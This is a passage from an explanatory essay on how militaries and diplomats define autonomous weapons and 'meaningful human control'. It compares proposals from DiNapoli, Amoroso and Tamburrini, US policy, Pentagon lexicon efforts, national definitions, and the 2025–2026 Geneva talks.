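| Red Cross, 2017 | Predictability, enough understanding of the weapon and its surroundings, and limits on its targets, area and time | Yes |
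| DiNapoli, 2026 | A person's ability to understand and shape what the system does | Not for every attack |

The main disagreement is over whether a human must be able to intervene. Under a strict reading of the ICRAC, Article 36 and Red Cross proposals, a pilot lacks meaningful control over a homing missile that nobody can call back, even though armed forces have long used such missiles. DiNapoli therefore thinks requiring the ability to intervene makes the standard too narrow.

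In DiNapoli's alternative, people can control a system by designing and testing it, by operating it, or by overseeing it. If they do less of one, they must do more of another. DiNapoli compares this to a father walking in a park with his own child and a neighbour's. He trusts his own child to stop at the road because he has spent years teaching her, but he may have to take the other child's hand.

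This explains how a well-tested weapon might need less supervision, but it is hard to see how anyone would measure how much testing makes up for an absent operator. Tests also cover only the situations that someone thought of, and the Red Cross doubts that control during development and deployment can make up for having little or none when the weapon selects and attacks a target. Tests before the 2003 war did reveal Patriot's misclassifications, but the Army fielded it anyway.

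*Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (Technology and Society, 2019), by a robotics professor and former US Navy fighter pilot, raises "meaningful human certification" as an alternative to meaningful human control. Certification would shift attention from the person at the controls to the people who approve the weapon. A control statement should name the approvers whether or not certification replaces control.

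### Different rules for different weapons

Daniele Amoroso, a lawyer, and Guglielmo Tamburrini, a philosopher, argue that no single rule about control can suit every weapon. The Dutch government, for example, has held that commanders can exercise meaningful control when they plan an attack. This might work for a fixed target they already know about, but it works badly for a Harpy, which can search for hours while an enemy moves a radar next to a school.

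At the other extreme, a rule that allows no autonomy would ban defences like Phalanx and Israel's Iron Dome, which most governments accept. A compromise that puts a human on the loop for every weapon would allow those defences, but it would also allow attacks so fast that the human could only watch. Amoroso and Tamburrini add that automation bias gets worse when a person can only override a decision the machine has already made.

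Whatever the weapon, they want people to be the ones who catch its failures, take legal responsibility for what it does, and make the moral decision to take a life. How much control this requires depends on what the weapon does, where it does it and how it works. Their default is a slightly modified version of Sharkey's levels 1 and 2. States could agree on exceptions, written as "if-then" rules. For example, a human who can override the weapon may be sufficient if it only defends against objects such as missiles and its surroundings are simple enough.

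Under this approach, the patrol boat would have two firing rules. The gun might fire by itself at uncrewed attack boats in open water while the operator watches, if states had agreed to such an exception. A person would have to choose the target if it had people aboard or if the patrol boat was anywhere near a fishing fleet. The control statement would then need two rows for firing and a third for who decides which rule applies. If the software decides whether an approaching boat has people aboard, it has more control than the two firing rows show.

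Amoroso and Tamburrini's approach fits the evidence better than Sharkey's blanket verdicts, and it explains the exception Sharkey made for defences against missiles. But it brings back some of the old arguments about definitions, because states would have to agree on what counts as "defensive" and how simple the surroundings must be. Their default also makes progress depend on governments agreeing, which they have been slow to do.

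In November 2026, a review conference of the UN convention that covers autonomous weapons ended without a mandate to negotiate a binding treaty, according to JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026). The convention works by consensus, and the United States and Russia were among the states that opposed the mandate. Government experts will draft a text in 2027 and 2028, and states will decide later whether it should be binding. The Red Cross regretted the outcome and again called for rules that preserve "meaningful human control".

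### Why the United States prefers "judgment"

The United States has repeatedly rejected meaningful human control as an international standard, and its own policy directive calls for human judgment instead. According to War on the Rocks, the directive deliberately omits "human in the loop" because exercising judgment is not the same as being in the loop.

A commander can exercise good judgment in deciding to launch a weapon but have no control over what it does afterwards. The American wording therefore fits homing missiles, and it fits Patriot's automatic mode if commanders choose carefully when to use it. A standard that requires a person to be able to intervene would rule out the missiles and might rule out Patriot, whose operators can have almost no time to react.

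DiNapoli thinks the disagreement is partly about the word "control". A 2018 American working paper repeatedly treated it as "manual control", which suggests someone physically steering the weapon. DiNapoli considers this too narrow and argues that the Pentagon already applies something like meaningful human control through its testing, training and oversight. The word cannot be the whole problem, since UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute, notes that the 2012 version of the directive used "human control" in its definition of semi-autonomous weapons.

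But a Harpy launch that satisfies the American standard would fail the Red Cross's 2017 proposal unless someone could intervene during the flight. The two sides would disagree about whether to allow the Harpy, but they could still accept the same statement of who controls it: the commander chooses the area and the launch time, the software chooses the radar, and nobody can call the weapon back.

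## Could one shared set of definitions do the job instead?

The main alternative to control statements is to keep words like "autonomous" and "semi-autonomous" and give each one a single official meaning. People already use these words in briefings, contracts and orders, so nobody would have to learn a new way to describe a robot. If every service agreed that an "autonomous" vehicle plans its own route without a radio link, an Army engineer who heard a nearby Navy crawler called "autonomous" would know what that meant.

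The Navy and Army scales measure different things, so whoever writes a shared standard would have to decide what "autonomous" measures. At least one service would then need another word for what it used to grade. Supporters can also argue that the words cause trouble only because people disagree about them, and that the kilogram is a good unit even though merchants once used different pounds. That comparison doesn't fit the two scales, because the different pounds all measured weight.

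### If vendors choose the words

In *Without a Standard for Autonomy, the U.S. Military Will Get Lost*, Yamada and Schaefer (2025) want the Pentagon to set a common language for autonomy. They report that some companies use "autonomy" for features that help an operator, while others reserve it for something like Skynet, the computer network in the Terminator films. Sales staff call anything from an advanced autopilot to a fully independent machine "autonomous." If the Pentagon doesn't define the terms, companies will define them through marketing, and officials will struggle to tell what they are buying.

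Yamada works for the consultancy Booz Allen, and Schaefer works for Shield AI, which develops autonomy software. They acknowledge a commercial interest. A single standard would probably suit their employers, which could sell one product to every service. Their complaint about marketing is still credible because they are criticizing their own industry.

One of their examples is the Army's Low Altitude Stalking and Strike Ordnance programme, which is meant to give infantry a portable flying munition that can loiter, track a moving target with its own sensors and strike it. A salesperson could truthfully call the munition autonomous. But in most of the ways the Army might use it, a person still selects the target and confirms the attack, which would make it semi-autonomous under Directive 3000.09.

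An agreed vocabulary would help, because the salesperson and the Army would have to use the same word. But an infantry commander still would not know what happens in the uses that "most" does not cover. For that, the label would have to apply to a particular way of using the munition, and the commander would need to know which way applied that day.

Yamada and Schaefer's other example is a crisis in the Taiwan Strait. The Air Force, Navy and Marine Corps would have to work together, but each service is developing its own approach to autonomy. Yamada and Schaefer write that if the services' machines could not communicate, they would be like radios that cannot transmit across the battlefield.

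### Shared words and shared message formats

The Taiwan example is mostly about incompatible machines, which is a different problem from ambiguous words. Yamada and Schaefer treat the two as one problem when they argue that systems cannot communicate effectively without a shared taxonomy. A Navy boat and an Air Force drone need a common way to encode a position, a fuel level or an order to move. They can have one even if their crews disagree about whether either machine is autonomous. The crews could also agree on every definition and still have machines that cannot read each other's messages.

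Yamada and Schaefer's model for a standard is the Universal Serial Bus (USB), released in 1996. Before then, people often had to open a computer and install hardware to connect a printer or scanner. USB solved this by standardising how devices exchange data and receive power. Unlike the designers of an autonomy scale, USB's designers did not have to grade how much a device does without a human.

The number of translators saved by a common format grows quickly with the number of kinds of robot. Suppose the services have 12 kinds, each with its own message format. Connecting every pair directly would take 12 × 11 ÷ 2 = 66 two-way translators. A common format would take only 12, one for each kind. Adding a thirteenth kind would take 12 more translators without the common format, but only one with it.

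The Pentagon has made some progress toward shared definitions through "government reference architectures", which are standard frameworks for designing and connecting systems. One, written to help engineers integrate payloads quickly, now also covers autonomy. The Air Force also has a standard for command-and-control messages. But each service still follows its own frameworks, and allies have their own.

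Message formats do not entirely remove the need for shared meanings. Suppose a commander's software sends the order "engage target 14" to two armed robots. Both read the message correctly, but one takes it as permission to fire and shoots, while the other aims and asks its operator for approval. The order to bring Patriot's launchers to "ready" caused a similar problem in 2003.

A message standard for weapons should therefore specify what each command makes the robot do, whether a person must then approve the action, and what happens if the next message never arrives. A control statement contains much the same information, and engineers can write all of it down without defining "autonomous".

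### Standard words plus a list of subsystems

Annett and colleagues, fellows at the Pentagon's National Defense University, propose a middle course in which the Pentagon adopts one official lexicon defining automatic, remote, semi-autonomous and autonomous functions. The definitions would emphasise who or what has the authority to decide, how far the machine interprets its surroundings, and how much human oversight it needs. The Pentagon would use the same terms in joint doctrine, purchasing documents and training, and would work with allies on shared versions.

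They also want people to stop describing a whole machine as "autonomous" in technical documents and operational briefings, and to identify instead which subsystems are automatic, which are remotely controlled and which can make decisions themselves. The table applies this to an invented munition, similar to the Army's, and compares the result with a control statement.

| Subsystem | Description by subsystem | What a control statement would add |
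|---|---|---|
| Navigation | Automatic, between points the operator sets | Whether the operator can redirect it in flight |
| Tracking | Autonomous, once the operator marks a target | What it does if the target drives behind a building |
| Target selection | Remote | Who may select a target, and how long they have |
| Attack | Remote, with the operator's confirmation | How late the operator can cancel |
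| Communications | Radio link to the operator | Whether it attacks, circles or lands if the link drops |

The middle column is far more informative than "semi-autonomous". Annett and colleagues also accept much of the case for control statements, because they agree that one label for a whole machine can hide who makes which decision. They emphasize decision authority, which is close to asking who is in control. If the Pentagon added the right-hand column to Annett and colleagues' list, it would have a control statement with standard words for some of its entries.

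The standard terms still need work. Annett and colleagues want "semi-autonomous" in the lexicon but don't define it, as they do automatic, remote and autonomous systems. They also want documents to state which subsystems have "particular levels" of autonomous decision-making, but they don't choose a scale for those levels, so the Navy and the Army could repeat their disagreement over each subsystem.

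The lexicon's definitions may also conflict with existing policy. They class missile defence interceptors as automatic, whereas Directive 3000.09 treats Patriot's wartime mode as autonomous. An officer could learn in a doctrine course that an engagement was automatic and then read in a weapons review that it was autonomous. The Pentagon could avoid this by using the directive's definitions for weapons and the lexicon's for everything else, but "autonomous" would then have different meanings for a robot boat and its gun.

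### What short labels are good for

With a shared definition, lawyers can expect a term to mean the same thing in each contract that uses it, and officials can compare bids more easily. But the term does not guarantee that two products will behave alike. Two patrol boats could both satisfy a contract for a "semi-autonomous" weapon even if one locks its gun after losing its link and the other continues its attack, so a buyer who cares about the difference has to specify it.

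Training needs short terms too. A recruit cannot begin with 20 control statements, and a few general categories make each new robot easier to learn. Annett and colleagues want military courses to teach the categories together with how people interact with each kind of machine. That seems a sensible way to start, provided the course then covers the particular robot.

Shared definitions matter most in statistics. Suppose the Navy runs 100 missions with crewless boats. An operator steers the boat on 60 of them, with one collision, and the boat steers itself on the other 40, with four collisions. The collision rate for autonomous boats is 5 per cent (five in 100) if "autonomous" means having no crew aboard, but 10 per cent (four in 40) if it means that the boat steers itself. Anyone who compared the Navy's rate with the Army's without checking the definitions could be wrong about which service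 had safer robots.

In *The lack of a shared lexicon is undermining responsible AI-military integration*, Warner and Romansky (2026) argue more broadly for a common way to talk about military AI across services, agencies and countries. They regard missing definitions and unreliable data as a bigger obstacle to governing military AI than advanced weapons. They also connect shared terms with shared collections of data, including a database called AIMID. Sharing data is a good reason to agree on categories, since nobody can combine records that count different things. But the categories need not include "autonomous", and in the collision example a column recording who was steering would be enough.

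A treaty also needs general categories. Governments cannot negotiate a control statement for every type of drone, and new types would appear before they finished.

Despite these advantages, earlier standards have a poor record. Even with ALFUS available, its first client wrote another scale. A better definition of "autonomous" would also not remove companies' mixed motives for using the word, which can help them win a contract but can also subject a weapon to a senior review. The same company may therefore want to use the word in its brochure but avoid it in its paperwork.

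Borrowing an existing vocabulary would at least be quicker. CSET's *A Common Language for Responsible AI*, from a research centre at Georgetown University, recommends that the Pentagon adopt terms from NIST's draft framework for managing AI risks instead of writing its own, except for "responsible" and "traceable", which CSET considers specific to the Pentagon's needs. Sharing terms could reduce misunderstandings between the Pentagon and civilian engineers. But these terms describe the qualities of responsible AI, so they would not define what makes a boat autonomous.

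People can also learn each other's meanings without adopting a single set. Brookings' *Glossary of artificial intelligence terms* came out of unofficial talks on AI and national security that American and Chinese experts began in 2019. The two teams decided to build parallel glossaries so that each would know precisely what the other meant. The Navy and the Army could do the same, noting, for example, that a naval officer's "autonomous" can mean out of contact, while an Army engineer's can mean good at crossing rough ground. The glossary could not convert one service's grades into the other's, but it would give the reader a reason to ask what the writer meant.

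### Who could impose a standard?

Unlike the voluntary ALFUS group, the Pentagon can make the services use its terms. The pending update to Directive 3000.09 could clarify the terms for weapons. A standard for unarmed boats and trucks would need a separate document or a much broader directive.

The direct reporting portfolio manager for unmanned offensive and defensive systems might help. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the creation of this post in a memo, according to *Under new management* (Williams, July 2026). The post covers the Pentagon's systems and is separate from the Navy manager's job that followed in August. It is unclear whether the memo gives the manager any say over definitions.

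If the manager controls requirements or money, a formal dictionary might not be necessary. The manager could refuse to fund a robot until its maker fills in a standard form stating who makes each decision and what happens when the link fails. Companies would then have a strong reason to fill it in, which they never had with ALFUS.

The proposed Autonomous Warfare Command is another candidate. It would be the military's 12th combatant command, according to Peniston (2026), in *Hegseth plans ‘Autonomous Warfare Command’*. The Pentagon wants it to bring scattered drone efforts under one four-star headquarters. A team called Project Agincourt is setting it up, and the team's leaders, Owen West and Max Strasiser, issued a one-page memo on 30 November 2026. Vincent reports these deadlines from it:

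| Deadline | Task |
|---|---|
| 4 December 2026 | Send guidance to the joint force and direct the services on career fields for robotics |
| 31 December 2026 | Consult Congress on the command's proposed powers, including over purchasing |
| 7 January 2027 | Nominate the first permanent commander |
| 1 October 2027 | Reach initial operating capability |

None of these tasks is to define autonomy. The command's approved mission is to work with industry to build and sustain affordable uncrewed forces quickly, and it does not mention terminology either. The guidance to the joint force could still include definitions.

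The instruction on career fields comes closest to a task of this kind. To create a career in robotics, a service has to decide which machines its specialists will operate and what they need to know about them. If each service writes its own course, it will probably teach its new specialists its own vocabulary. Sharing even the introductory lessons could get the services using common terms before anyone issues a formal standard.

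A permanent command would have more reason to maintain a standard than the programme offices that wrote the old scales, because it would have to use robots from every service together. But creating a new combatant command requires legislation. According to the memo, the defense secretary can delegate "available authorities" without legislation, but it is unclear whether these would be enough to make the Navy and the Army change their terms.

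### Twelve official definitions

No American office could impose a definition on other countries. Taddeo and Blanchard (2022), in *A Comparative Analysis of the Definitions of Autonomous Weapons Systems*, compared 12 definitions that states and international organisations gave between 2012 and 2020. The table shows six of them in shortened form and how their wording applies to two weapons.

| Source of the definition | What makes a weapon autonomous | Harpy | Patriot, wartime mode |
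|---|---|---|---|
| United States, 2012 | It can select and engage targets without further human intervention, even if a person supervises | Yes | Yes |
| Red Cross, 2016 | It can select and attack targets without human intervention | Yes | Yes |
| Netherlands, 2017 | It selects and engages targets that match set criteria, and nobody can stop the attack after launch | Yes | No |
| France, 2016 | It has no link at all to the chain of command, and no such weapon exists yet | No | No |
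| United Kingdom, 2018 | It understands higher-level intent and direction | No | No |
| China, 2018 | Nobody can stop it, it kills regardless of conditions or targets, and it learns in ways people do not expect | No | No |

These differences affect what a country gives up when it supports a ban. China's position would exempt from a ban any weapon that someone can switch off. British officials said they had no plans to develop autonomous weapons, but under their definition such a weapon would need a kind of understanding that no AI system had when Taddeo and Blanchard wrote, so the statement placed little restriction on weapons Britain might build. By August 2020, 30 states had endorsed a pre-emptive ban without a shared definition of what it would cover.

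Even one government can have trouble keeping to one definition. Britain adopted NATO's definition of an autonomous system without withdrawing its own definitions from 2016 and 2018. China's 2018 definition was much narrower than one its armed forces used in 2011, which covered weapons that use AI to pursue, distinguish and destroy targets automatically.

Careful drafting could reduce the disagreement that comes from confusion, but some of the disagreement is deliberate. Taddeo and Blanchard quote a 2017 warning from UNIDIR that supporters and opponents of these weapons would each seek a definition that served their interests. A government that benefits from a narrow definition has no reason to accept a wider one just because it is clearer.

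Taddeo and Blanchard want a neutral definition based on autonomy, the ability to adapt, human control and purpose. They keep autonomy separate from control, because a machine may be able to work without a person and still be under a person's control. They think many of the problems with these weapons concern how much control people should have, whatever the machine can do. Their work on defining autonomy therefore raises a question that a control statement is meant to answer.

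### Nearly agreed words in Geneva

Government experts meeting under the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons have since come much closer to a common description. Their draft, the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), describes a lethal autonomous weapon as an integrated combination of weapons and technology that can "identify, select, and engage a target" without an operator intervening in those tasks. A weapon still counts if a person set the parameters for its targets, so the description would cover the Harpy. It could also cover a drone that receives its targets from separate software, since the parts don't have to be in one machine.

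According to a United Nations transcript, the group's chair explained in September 2026 that a later version considers what a system can do, not the purpose it was designed for. The group had considered definitions based on purpose but had not adopted them. Tan notes that some weapons can already operate fully autonomously but are semi-autonomous in service only because doctrine and policy limit them. On the chair's reading, those weapons would seem to be autonomous regardless of those limits.

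The chair also addressed the question raised by Tan's scattered tanks, defining a "specific group of targets" as one that the people planning or carrying out the attack have picked out themselves, such as a particular formation. If they give the weapon only a category of target and let it find the targets, the weapon still counts as autonomous. This definition is close to the American rule, and neither settles how long a formation remains the same group after it scatters.

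Nigeria's delegate called the proposed description clear, functional and technologically neutral, according to another United Nations transcript. Turkey was ready to accept the text too, but only on certain conditions. Its delegate said the references to human judgement and control created no new legal standards and did not require constant direct control of a weapon. Turkey also did not want the work to become a step towards a binding treaty.

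The draft asks for "context-appropriate human judgement and control", which combines "judgement", the word the United States prefers, with "control", the word the Red Cross prefers. Each side can accept the phrase and read it differently. A UN webinar had discussed this problem in May 2026. *A Shared Vocabulary for Military AI* (Richard, 2026) reports that parties to multilateral talks can broadly agree on words but continue to disagree about what the words require. Some panellists at the webinar said this happens because engineers narrow a term until they can measure it, while lawyers and diplomats may deliberately leave room for interpretation.

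The panellists wanted states to endorse a common taxonomy that breaks concepts such as human oversight down by function, domain and scale, which is more specific than a list of definitions. The Geneva draft is also most useful where it is specific. It recommends limits on a weapon's types of target, area, duration and number of attacks, and recommends that people be able to deactivate the weapon in time or that the weapon disable itself. A commander could act on any of those limits without knowing which definition of autonomy the diplomats had chosen.

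States nearly agreed on how to describe autonomous weapons, but the review conference in November 2026 did not produce a mandate for a treaty. JURIST reports that seven states, including Austria, Brazil and Mexico, led the push for binding rules. The campaign group Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported negotiating them or were open to it. The United States preferred voluntary norms, and Russia argued that existing law already covers these weapons. Both objected to new binding rules, and a clearer definition of "autonomous" would not have made such rules more acceptable to them.
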